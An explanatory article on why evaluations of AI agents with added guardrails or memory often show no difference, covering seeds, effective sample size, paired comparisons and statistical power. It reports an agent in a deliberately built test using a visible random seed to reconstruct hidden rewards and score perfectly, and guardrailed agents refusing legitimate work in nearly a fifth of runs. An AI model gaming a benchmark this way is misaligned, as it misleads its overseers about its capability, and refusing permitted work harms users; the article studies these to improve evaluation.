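# Null results when agents with added safety or memory components are tested on fixed seeds and small benchmarks

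## What is being tested when a safety or memory component is added to an agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a request, chooses an action such as a database query or a shell command, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the job or stops without finishing. Because agents can delete files and refund tickets, researchers add components to make them safer or more reliable. A guardrail checks each action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. A memory stores what happened in earlier tasks and adds the relevant parts to the model's input in later ones. Some designs combine the two. To test a component, researchers usually run the agent with and without it on the same tasks and compare the scores. The scores are sometimes equal, which can happen for several different reasons.

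### The standard experiment

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested the value of adding one component to an agent, a set of rules written in ordinary program code. One rule checks that a ticket belongs to the customer before an airline agent may cancel it. They compared a baseline version of the agent without the rules to a version with them, on the same 50 customer-service tasks. Each version is an arm, each task with its data and goal fixed is an instance, and one attempt by one arm at one instance is a run.

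The researchers measured the success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes, here on the first try, and the violation rate, which is the share in which it breaks at least one rule. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the baseline agent broke a checkable rule in 20% of tasks, and another 10% stayed undecided. Adding the rules brought violations to zero by construction, because the code rejects every noncompliant call. The success rate rose from 0.68 to 0.70, or from 34 tasks to 35.

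A safety test needs to measure both rule violations and completed legitimate work, because an agent that refuses everything never breaks a rule. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) distilled 461 records of coding-agent failures into 15 written guardrails and tested an agent with and without them on 100 fresh tasks, running each task three times per condition. The guardrails reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7%. But the agent with guardrails dropped or refused legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which the agent without them never did.

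*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) turned 40 ordinary desktop tasks into 45 test tasks, each with a planted hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history in a browser that also holds other history that should be kept. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely both with and without a guardrail. Unsafe completions fell from 37.8% without the guardrail to 33.3% with it, or from 17 tasks to 15. The success rates were equal because the guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one but stopped one run that would have succeeded. It also stopped a second unsafe run, and the other 42 tasks ended the same way in both arms. The success-rate comparison is a null result, meaning that it finds no statistically detectable difference between the arms. The drop of two unsafe completions in 45 is also too small to distinguish from chance.

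Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In an agent benchmark, the seed may determine the starting layout of an environment, the order of the test cases, or the words that the model samples. It can also have effects that nobody intended. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran one agent twice on 400 attack cases and changed only a seed inside the Python interpreter. That seed determined where the attacker's tool appeared in the agent's list of tools, and 59 of the 400 outcomes changed. When they repeated a run with the same seed, all 400 outcomes stayed the same.

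### Two components: AGrail and LiSA

AGrail (Luo, Dai et al., 2025) is a guardrail that stores safety checks in a memory and edits them with use. Suppose an agent proposes to move a file. AGrail first rewrites the action in plain language and as a command, then uses both versions to look up stored checks for similar actions. A language model called the "Analyzer" revises those checks, merges duplicates and adds new ones. A second copy of the model, the "Executor", deletes redundant or wrong checks and carries out the rest, either by reasoning or by calling a tool. For the file move, a useful check is whether the destination already has a file of the same name, which the move would overwrite. If the results show that the action is unsafe, AGrail blocks it. The edited checks go back into memory for the next similar action.

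Luo and colleagues tested AGrail, a guardrail that judges web-agent actions against safety rules, with and without its memory. Built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 95.6 without memory and 99.1 with a memory that kept updating during the test. Built on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it went from 67.9 to 84.1. The same memory design therefore added 3.5 points on one model and 16.2 on the other, largely because the Claude version had only 4.4 points left to gain. Such an experiment measures what a component adds to a particular model on a particular set of instances, and the result may not hold for a different model or set.

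*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed guardrail that answers every case with "allow" or "refuse". Users report some of its mistakes, and a larger model periodically turns these reports into general policies, for example that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. Where similar cases have opposite labels, LiSA also writes narrower rules for each side. At the default setting, a general policy needs about five confirmations without a contradiction before LiSA gives it to the guardrail. When no policy or rule applies to a case, the original guardrail decides alone.

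Kim and colleagues simulated deployments of five to ten days in which each system learned only from its own reported mistakes, then scored it on cases it had never seen. Their measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives "allow" and "refuse" cases equal weight. With one of the two models they tried, the average scores across three benchmarks and five seeds were 0.818 for the unaided guardrail, 0.857 for AGrail and 0.962 for LiSA. A component that learns from past errors can therefore make a measurable difference, so a tie should not be the default expectation for this kind of design.

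These tests score the guardrail's verdicts on prepared cases, though, and a guardrail that classifies single actions well may still make little difference when attached to a working agent. The guardrail that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used had classified 79.9% of 324 isolated actions correctly, the best of those they tried. It did much worse on actions taken from the hazardous tasks, which were the ones that mattered when the agent ran.

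### Fifty passes out of fifty

Suppose a team has built an office agent that can read mail and edit shared files. They add a memory of past failures, which the agent consults before each action. They write ten safety scenarios. In one, a careless response to "tidy up this folder" would delete a colleague's only copy of a contract. The team runs the agent with and without the memory, once on each scenario with each of five seeds, which makes 50 runs per version. A run passes if the agent finishes the job and breaks no rule. Both versions pass all 50 runs.

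The example is invented, but each of the explanations it leaves open has a counterpart in published work.

The memory may do nothing, perhaps because the retrieved notes are irrelevant or the model doesn't use them. In that case, the tie accurately reflects the component's lack of effect.

The memory may also work but never have had occasion to act. When LiSA finds no applicable policy for a case, the guardrail is the same with LiSA as without it. Even in Dai and Wang's experiment, where every task contained a step designed to provoke bad behaviour, reviewers attributed no effect to the guardrails in 139 of 300 guarded runs. A benchmark meant to test memory can also fail to require it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examines a task in which a system sees a coloured cube, loses sight of it, and must then pick out that colour. The second attempt replays the same seed and shows the cube again,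 so the system doesn't need to remember anything from the first attempt. In all 1,976 completed pairs of attempts that the paper checked, both attempts began from the same seed and the same opening image.

Perhaps the plain agent already passed every task, so adding memory could not raise its pass rate. *SafeMCP* (2026) describes a related problem with a benchmark for power-seeking behaviour. GPT-4o was often cautious enough by itself that the behaviour never appeared, so the researchers added Gemini 2.0 Flash as a more informative subject. In those GPT-4o runs, an added component would have had no occasion to act and no room to improve the result, but a component can also act when there is no room to improve. An agent might start towards the contract file, read a warning from its memory and turn back, when it would have noticed the mistake unaided one step later. The memory affected that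 run, but the score would have been the same without it.

The runs may also have been copies of one another. If the seed changes nothing that reaches the agent, all five runs of a scenario are identical, and the 50 passes count as only ten. Bounite and Iklassov point out that fixing a seed makes reruns identical, which reproducibility requires but which also hides any effect the seed has.

The experiment may also have had too few runs to show a difference. An agent that fails once in a hundred attempts has about a 60% chance of completing 50 independent runs without a failure. Even if the memory removed that failure entirely, the most likely result would still be 50 successes out of 50 both with and without it. For a harm that occurs at this rate, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299 independent test prompts to bring the chance of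 missing it below 5%.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. For the same two scores, the scenarios might be too easy, the seeds might have no effect on the runs, and the memory might be useless. No single remedy addresses all of these problems. Adding seeds helps only when there are too few runs, and only if the new seeds do not produce copies of existing runs.

### "No difference was found" and "there is no difference"

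The team can truthfully report that it found no difference between the two agents. The claim that no difference exists is broader, because it also covers how the agents would behave in runs that nobody performed. How well the finding supports that claim depends partly on power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. An experiment with low power will usually produce a null result whether or not the component works.

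The airline tasks show how large a difference can fail to reach statistical significance. With the older model GPT-4o, Hong and colleagues saw successes rise from 18 tasks in 50 to 24 when they added the rules. Most operators would want six more completed tasks in 50. Yet the p-value was 0.18, which means that if the rules had no effect on success, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 18 times in 100. By the usual standard of 5 in 100, this is a null result. For GPT-5, with 34 successes against 35, the p-value was 1.00, which means the test found no sign of a difference but does not establish that the arms are equal. Hong and colleagues warn that their tests may detect only large effects, because a single benchmark run cost about 80 dollars, which limited how often they could repeat it.

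*When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's agent system, states that the absence of a significant result is not evidence of equivalence or of zero effect. A small estimate is not enough evidence either. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, nine of the 24 comparisons on one task fell within the range that the researchers had declared too small to matter. They still declined to call the task a null, because 13 of the 24 comparisons could not have detected an effect of the size they reported. Supporting a claim of "no difference" requires stating beforehand how large a difference would matter and then showing that the data exclude it.

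A clean result still has value, as Kaur argues, because the absence of a harm is informative when that harm is fairly common. With 520 prompts, and comparing a harm rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%, a clean result is evidence about 1.4 times as strong as a single observed harm. If the runs in the invented example were independent, 50 passes suggest that neither agent fails often on those ten scenarios. This is evidence about how safe the agents are, but the team asked what the memory adds, and two perfect scores are much weaker evidence about that.

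High statistical power does not guarantee that a score can register a change in behaviour, as *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) makes explicit. One of its experiments produced a difference of 0.000 and a p-value of 1.0, but the researchers declined to present this as a well-powered null. Their simulations gave the design a 99.8% chance of detecting a large effect at a sample size of 20, but did not rule out medium or small effects. The simulations also assumed that any effect would reach the outcome being scored, which the power figure cannot confirm. The office agent's pass mark has the same weakness: if the plain agent never fails those ten scenarios, running them more times cannot show an improvement from memory.

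## What does a fixed seed hold constant, and what do repeated runs add?

The office-agent study ran each of its ten scenarios with five seeds and counted 50 runs per version. Five runs of one scenario may be five pieces of evidence or only one, depending on what the seed changed. In a language-model agent, the seed usually controls only part of what can vary between runs.

### Where the randomness comes from

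Some of the randomness comes from training. A neural network starts with random weights and receives its data in shuffled order, so training it twice with different seeds produces two different models. Researchers who train small agents from scratch can repeat the training and measure how much the results vary. A team that builds on a finished language model cannot, because every run uses the same trained model. Similarly, if the team fills the office agent's memory once, before the test, all 50 runs use the same collection of past failures, and changing the evaluation seed cannot show how the agent would perform with a different collection.

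A benchmark's own seed typically controls random choices in the environment. For the office agent, a generator could use the seed to choose the file names, the order of the messages and the folder that holds the only copy of the contract. If the team wrote the scenarios by hand with no random elements, changing the seed doesn't change them.

The model's choice of words is random too. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Some model servers accept a seed for this choice, but that seed is separate from the benchmark's seed, which affects the choice only if somebody wrote code to pass it to the server.

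Finally, the server's arithmetic can vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8 and then 101. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. The programmer Simon Willison summarises a different explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size changes with the load, so an agent's output can depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab released code that makes the results independent of batch size, but a team that rents a model over the internet cannot install it on the provider's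 machines.

A seed recorded as "seed = 42" in a results file may therefore control the environment, token sampling, both or neither. It may also affect the agent in unplanned ways, as when Bounite and Iklassov's seed reordered the list of tools. A team can find out what each seed affects by changing one at a time and comparing the full run transcripts.

### When a repeated run is only a copy

If every source of randomness is fixed, repeating a run confirms that the experiment is reproducible but gives no new information about how often the agent fails.

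Most repeated runs fall somewhere between copies and independent trials. Two runs of an easy scenario will probably both pass and two runs of a hard one will probably both fail, so one result helps to predict the other. Statisticians express this as a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all runs of a scenario always agree. For n runs in clusters of m, where a cluster here is the set of runs of one scenario, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

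effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If a single result has variance σ², the average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. When runs come in clusters of m, each run also has covariance ρσ² with each of the other m − 1 runs in its cluster, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent runs whose average would have the same variance.

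For the office agent, n is 50 and m is 5. If the seed changes nothing in a scenario and the rest of the system is deterministic, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 50 / (1 + 4), or 10. It would be 50 if the runs were fully independent.

Measured values lie well inside these limits. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across models on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. With ten tasks and five runs of each, the GAIA values would make 50 runs equivalent to between 12 and 23 independent ones, even though the agents' results varied from run to run.

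Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high correlation good because a consistent agent is a more dependable part of a larger system. They advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation also improves. But the more consistent an agent is on each task, the less evidence another run of the same task adds.

This calculation assumes the team wants to generalize from its ten scenarios to similar ones. If it cares only about those ten, differences between them no longer create uncertainty, and repeated runs do make the estimate of each one's pass rate more precise, provided the runs are not copies of one another.

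For a safety claim, 50 independent runs are much stronger evidence than 10. Fifty passes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 5.8%, while ten rule out only rates above 25.9%. If the team's 50 runs are 10 distinct runs, each repeated five times, an agent that fails in a quarter of such scenarios would still have a 5.6% chance of producing the same clean record.

Copies also distort the usual measure of precision, which is the standard deviation of the score across seeds. Suppose the office agent had passed nine of the ten scenarios, and every seed had produced the same runs. Each seed would then give a score of 90%, and the team would report 90% with a standard deviation of zero, which a reader could mistake for an extremely precise measurement. But with only ten scenarios, the score has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points as an estimate for scenarios of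 this kind. The standard deviation doesn't reflect that error, because it measures only variation between seeds, and here the seeds changed nothing.

The spread can also be zero when the runs differ but all end in the same result, which might happen if the scenarios are too easy. Scores alone cannot distinguish such runs from identical copies. With 50 passes out of 50, the team cannot even estimate ρ, because the results do not vary. It has to compare the transcripts and find the first token at which two runs of a scenario differ. If there is no such token, the runs are copies. If the runs differ early and still all pass, the team has more than ten runs' worth of behaviour to examine, even though the pass-or-fail scores show none of the variation.

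### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the largest measurement of this variation in a coding benchmark. The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in each of two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. They ran each pairing at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend, which made 12 configurations. Ten runs of all 500 tasks for each configuration produced 60,000 attempts.

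Scores varied across ten runs of the same configuration. The gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The model DeepSWE-preview, in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, solved 31.4% of tasks on average at its recommended temperature, but single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A team that ran it once could have published any figure in that range. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that many reported improvements of two or three points may be noise. The same noise can also hide a real improvement. If a component adds two points and the team tests the agent once with it and once without it, a good run without the component can match or beat a poor run with it.

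Smaller benchmarks have more of this noise because they have fewer tasks to average it out. The typical standard deviation between runs in the experiment was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. It would be about 4.7 points on 50 tasks of the same mixture and about 10.6 on ten, since the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. A difference of one task in 50, or 2 points, such as the one Hong and colleagues found with GPT-5, is therefore well within what two runs of the same agent could produce.

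Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Qwen3-32B, run in the R2E-Gym scaffold, scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0, a slightly wider range than at its recommended setting. The standard deviation did not fall in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. In one pairing it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, but that increase could be chance, since there were ten runs at each setting.

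Small differences between runs grow because an agent's earlier output becomes part of its input. Once one token differs, the probabilities of all later tokens change. At the recommended temperature, two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent typically diverged at the fifth token. At temperature 0, they diverged at about the 56th, which is still very early in a long transcript.

In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens on a task to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django. At the next token, one run went on to plan a "search" for the class, and the other planned to "check" the source code. The first run assumed a location, looked in a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and failed. The second looked through a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. If two arms had each run this task once, a researcher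 could have attributed that difference to a component that had nothing to do with it.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the larger Devstral-2 stayed at about 64%. If a team sets the temperature to 0 to make runs repeatable, the results may still vary between runs and may misrepresent the agent it plans to deploy.

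Repeated runs show how reliably an agent succeeds, provided they are not copies of each other. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would solve more than a third of the tasks on some attempts and not others. A safety component might affect only such tasks, by making an agent that usually avoids a mistake always avoid it. One run per scenario would often not show that change.

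All these runs used the same 500 tasks, so the figures describe evaluation noise, which is the variation in scores when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They do not show how much the scores would change with a different set of tasks.

### A fixed world with a model that still varies

Benchmark designers can fix a test environment much more easily than the model's behavior. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built the 106 office tasks in *SaaS-Bench* on 23 real business applications. They locked the software versions, configuration files, start-up scripts and initial database contents, and restored the starting state before each task. (They call the initial contents "seed data", which is unrelated to random seeds.) Every agent therefore begins a task in the same conditions, but these measures do not fix what the model does next.

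*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) sets out this division explicitly. In the paper, an agent receives 26 notes about a simulated world, on things such as open paths and prices, and then works for 2,000 steps while some of the facts change without notice. Rechecking a note uses up actions the agent could have spent on its tasks, so the ERRAND component estimates when a recheck is worth the actions it uses. The main comparison was with an "eager" policy that rechecks the most doubtful note whenever its budget allows.

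At the start, each run records a fingerprint made up of the evaluation code, task list, schedule of world changes and seed. Wu and colleagues compare two runs only if their fingerprints match, but they state that the fingerprint fixes only the world, while token sampling on the model server remains nondeterministic. Repeating a run reproduces the seed's world and, over many runs, the same distribution of results, but not the individual score. When a paper on language-model agents describes its seeds as deterministic, the description can usually mean no more than this.

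Under the main budget, ERRAND succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps and the eager policy on 61.9%, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.0 points across five seeds. Each standard deviation combines variation between worlds with variation in the model's sampling. Separating the two would take several runs on each seed.

Wu and colleagues also avoid counting related results as independent. One of their comparisons used 1,016 matched pairs of note uses, but these came from only eleven seeds, or about 92 pairs per seed. They based their statistics on the seeds. Analyzing the pairs as if they were independent would be what they call "pseudo-replication", which inflates the sample size. Even a small correlation can matter a great deal when clusters are large. Under the formula for effective sample size, a correlation of 0.05 in clusters of 92 would reduce 1,016 pairs to the equivalent of about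 180.

The office agent's five runs of a scenario may therefore differ even if the benchmark's seed does nothing. If the team uses a rented model at an ordinary temperature, the model's sampling adds some variation. Identical runs are more likely with a scripted agent, a local server set up for reproducible arithmetic, or a cache that returns a stored reply to any repeated request. Test software often includes such a cache to save money, and a team can leave it on without realising that the later runs only repeat the first.

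### Why researchers still want deterministic environments

Determinism is still useful despite the warning about copies. A deterministic run lets another team check a result exactly. It also lets a developer replay a failure, change one line of the agent's instructions and see whether the failure disappears. Bounite and Iklassov used exact reruns to trace changed outcomes to their seed. Determinism also saves money, because one run shows what the agent does in that exact situation and the team can spend the rest of its budget on new situations.

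Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that websites and business software suit people, who tolerate shuffled search results and changing pages, but not agents that must complete long chains of steps. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, a chain of six steps succeeds only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and at 0.8 per step it succeeds 26% of the time. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never retries, so it overstates the problem for an agent that notices an error and recovers. Ding and Wang want environments that give stable, correctly ranked and checkable answers within a known time.

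They focus mainly on the environments in which companies deploy agents, but they also describe current benchmarks, including SWE-bench, as partly random. Changes in the environment can distort a comparison. If a web page changes between the plain agent's run and the run with the component, the difference in scores may have nothing to do with the component.

Ding and Wang also separate consistency from correctness. An environment that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly repeatable but scores zero on their measure of quality. Benchmarks need a similar distinction, because five identical passes are repeatable but can be a poor estimate of how the agent would do in other situations.

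A benchmark can keep the advantages of determinism and still test many worlds by using a generator that always builds the same world from the same seed, and drawing many seeds. The office team could replace five runs of each fixed scenario with five versions of it, each with different folders, wording and file locations, so that the seed changes what the agent has to deal with. Anyone with the seed could rebuild any version, and both arms could face the same versions, which allows a paired comparison. The versions would still resemble one another, so 50 of them would provide less evidence than 50 unrelated scenarios. Building the generator also takes work, and someone has to check that every version has a safe solution.

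The seeds must also stay hidden from the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. The environment's random seed was visible, and an agent used it to reconstruct the hidden rewards and choose the best option in every round. This raised the score from about 0.4 for a genuine strategy to a perfect 1.0. The agent's code looked like an ordinary, very successful strategy and opened no private files. The researchers built this test deliberately, so it shows that the shortcut is possible, not that it is common. They found no shortcut that had inflated a score in 139 ordinary runs from a smaller version of the same benchmark.

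Shao and colleagues also examined a sorting benchmark that generates 50 million numbers from a fixed seed and uses the same numbers in all five timed trials. A program could sort them once, store the answer and return it in the other four trials. The agent in their audit wrote a genuine sorting program, but the five trials still measured only how fast it sorted one list. They recommend a fresh, secret input for every trial. A benchmark's organisers can publish the seeds after testing, so that others can rebuild the worlds, and draw new seeds for the next test.

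## What happens when both agents face the same environment instances?

If the plain office agent gets easy scenarios and the agent with a memory gets hard ones, the memory can look harmful even if it helps. A team can avoid this with a paired comparison, which means running both agents on the same instances and averaging the differences between their results on each one. Pairing makes real differences easier to detect, but it also makes ties more common, because two agents that differ by one component behave the same way on many instances.

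### Why differences vary less than scores

Suppose the office team also counts how many of 100 files the agent puts in the right folder. On four instances the plain agent scores 40, 55, 70 and 85, and the agent with the memory scores 43, 59, 72 and 88. The differences are 3, 4, 2 and 3, so the average gain is 3 files, with a standard error of only 0.4. If the eight scores had come from eight unrelated instances, the same gain would have a standard error of about 13.6 and would be indistinguishable from chance.

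The general rule comes from the variance of a difference. Let A and B be the two arms' scores on an instance, with averages μ_A and μ_B. The variance of A − B is the average value of

((A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B))²

Expanding the square gives the squared deviation of A, the squared deviation of B, and minus twice their product. The averages of the first two are the variances, and the average of the product is the covariance, so

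Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If both arms have variance σ² and their scores have correlation r, the difference between their scores on one instance has variance 2σ²(1 − r), and the average difference over n instances has variance 2σ²(1 − r)/n. Here r compares two arms on the same instance, whereas ρ in the previous section compared repeated runs of one arm. If the arms run on unrelated instances, r = 0. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth, so 10 pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 100 unrelated runs of each arm.

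Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured this benefit in an economic simulator. A simulated government learned to set taxes for 100 households, either with or without the option of paying everyone a basic income. Each of 22 seeds fixed the starting conditions and training randomness for one run of each version. Sharma repeated this for three government goals (higher output, lower inequality, or both) and calculated the correlation between the two versions' results across seeds. Of the six correlations for output and wealth inequality, five were above 0.9 and one was 0.68.

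When the government pursued both goals, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. With the runs paired by seed, the 95% confidence interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they were unrelated, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The unpaired analysis would therefore have given a null result, and it would need about 21 times as many runs to reach the same precision. When the government pursued output alone, even the paired interval for wealth inequality included zero.

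Sharma suggests that the correlations are high because the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government learns, and the basic income only adjusts that regime. Language-model agents usually give lower correlations, since sharing an instance does not control the model's sampling. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about equal to the variance of one model's score. Scoring the two models on unrelated questions would give twice that variance, so pairing cuts it by about half, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

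Wang calculates that two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance without pairing, and by 8 with it. Also averaging repeated answers to each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points, because it removes most of the sampling noise. Wang also compared two versions of one model, further trained from the same starting point, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With pairing, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Also averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5. Comparing an agent with and without a component is similar, since both arms use the same model.

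### Sharing the random numbers

Simulation researchers have used a related method, called common random numbers, since the 1950s. To compare two ways of staffing a call centre, for example, they simulate both with the same callers ringing at the same times. Any difference in waiting times then comes from the staffing and not from an unusually busy day in one simulation.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to token sampling. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If two models receive the same random numbers and assign similar probabilities, they usually pick the same token. Each model's answers vary as much as before, but lucky and unlucky draws now tend to affect both models together.

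With this method, comparing two Llama models of different sizes on computer-science questions took 40% fewer samples, and the reduction reached 75% for more similar models. There was essentially no reduction for very different models, because their scores were uncorrelated. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, so a team that uses a hosted model can often share only the environment between the two agents.

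Shared random numbers also produce more ties. Suppose one arm passes an instance with probability 0.90 and the other with probability 0.95. If they sample independently, only the better arm passes in 9.5% of pairs (0.95 × 0.10), only the worse arm passes in 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05), and the other 86% are ties. Corvelo Benz and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the model outputs one of two one-token answers. In that case, with shared random numbers, the better arm passes whenever the worse one does, so it passes alone in 5% of pairs and the other 95% are ties. The average difference is 5 points with either kind of sampling.

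Corvelo Benz and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two models' answers to 500 open-ended questions. Sharing random numbers increased ties between a compressed version of one Llama model and three closely related models by 11% to 24%. The ranking still became more decisive. The original and the compressed version shared first place with independent sampling, but the original ranked first alone with shared random numbers. Lower noise may not fully explain this, because the two methods can rank three or more models differently even with unlimited samples.

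### When random streams fall out of step

Giving both arms the same seed doesn't guarantee that they face the same instance. If the office benchmark uses one random number generator for everything, each part of the program takes the next number in the seed's sequence. Suppose the memory uses ten numbers to shuffle its notes before the benchmark places the files. The plain agent doesn't use those ten numbers, so every later draw differs between the arms, and the contract may end up in different folders even though both runs are labeled "seed 3".

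*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with agents that learn to cross a simulated area of puddles. An agent with a larger neural network uses more random numbers to set its initial weights, so if the program has one global seed, agents with networks of different sizes start from different positions. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment.

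Giving both agents the same seed is enough if the environment makes all its random choices at the start. If it also draws random numbers during the run, one extra event can shift all the later draws. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, solved this problem for simulations of disease, in which an "agent" is a simulated person. They gave each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and reset the streams at each time step. The number a person receives then depends on the decision, the person and the time, not on what has happened to anyone else.

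They tested the method on a simulated programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth, using the same 250 seeds with and without the programme. In this model the programme could only prevent deaths, but some pairs of runs showed more deaths with it when a single random number generator was used, which never happened with separate streams. Matching the precision of separate streams with a single generator would have taken 38 times as many runs when the programme reached 10% of mothers, and three times as many when it reached 90%. The saving is largest when the programme affects few people, because the two simulations then stay mostly identical. Tests of a safety component that rarely acts should benefit in the same way.

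Separate streams cannot keep two runs similar once the component changes something. In Klein and colleagues' simulation of an HIV prevention programme, the reduction in the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted fell from 24-fold after 5 years to 1.4-fold after 50. Similarly, once a guardrail blocks a command, the two office agents see different results and choose different actions. Their scores are therefore probably less correlated on long tasks than on short ones.

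The correlation can even be negative. For example, a bold agent might pass five ordinary instances and fail five hazardous ones, while a guardrail makes it so cautious that it does the reverse. Both arms score 50%, but they disagree on every instance, and the variance of the difference is twice what unrelated instances would give. Sharma notes that pairing is less efficient than independent runs in such cases, although the analysis remains valid. The paired results also show that the guardrail changed every outcome, which readers couldn't tell from the two totals.

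A team can estimate whether common random numbers raised or lowered the variance from the paired runs alone. Pairing leaves each arm's own variance unchanged, so the team can add the two variances and compare the total with the variance of the paired differences, though with only ten pairs this estimate will be rough. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), a study of manufacturing and call-centre simulations, says the only way to find out is to repeat the runs without common random numbers, which seems too strict.

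### A component that rarely acts

A guardrail that blocks dangerous deletions makes no difference in a run where the agent deletes nothing. The trigger rate is the share of runs in which a situation arises where the component could change what the agent does. If the component has no effect in the remaining runs, then

average effect = trigger rate × effect when triggered

Suppose a trigger occurs in 5% of runs, and in those runs the component raises the pass rate from 30% to 90%. The gain is 60 points in those runs but only 3 points averaged over all runs (0.05 × 60).

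With 20 instances, the team would expect one trigger on average, and the chance of none is 36% (0.95²⁰). In that case, both arms will have identical scores if everything else is the same. Some triggered runs will also show no difference, because they pass without the component or fail with it. If the component never makes a result worse, each instance has a 3% chance of showing a difference, so 54% of 20-instance tests would show none (0.97²⁰), even though the component prevents most of the failures it was built for.

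With the ten office scenarios, the chance of no trigger at this rate is 60%. Running five seeds per scenario does not lower that chance if the runs are copies, because the effective sample size is still ten.

The formula applies to components that do nothing until a trigger occurs. A guardrail that only blocks actions can meet this condition, but a memory that adds notes to every prompt does not, because the extra text changes the model's token probabilities in every run. The notes might distract the agent on ordinary tasks. In the example, a loss of about 3.2 points in the 95% of runs without a trigger would cancel the 60-point gain in the other 5%, so the average effect would be about zero even though the component affected both kinds of run.

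### Counting the pairs that differ

When each run either passes or fails, the two arms in a pair can both pass, both fail, or differ. Pairs that differ are called discordant, and the exact McNemar test uses only these. If the component has no effect, each arm is equally likely to be the one that passes in a discordant pair.

If all n discordant pairs favour the same arm, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The factor of 2 is included because either arm could be the favoured one. Five such pairs give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six. If one pair favours the arm without the component, at least eight must favour the arm with it, and if two do, at least ten must. In the example above, where the arms differ on 3% of instances, a team would need about 200 instances to expect six discordant pairs.

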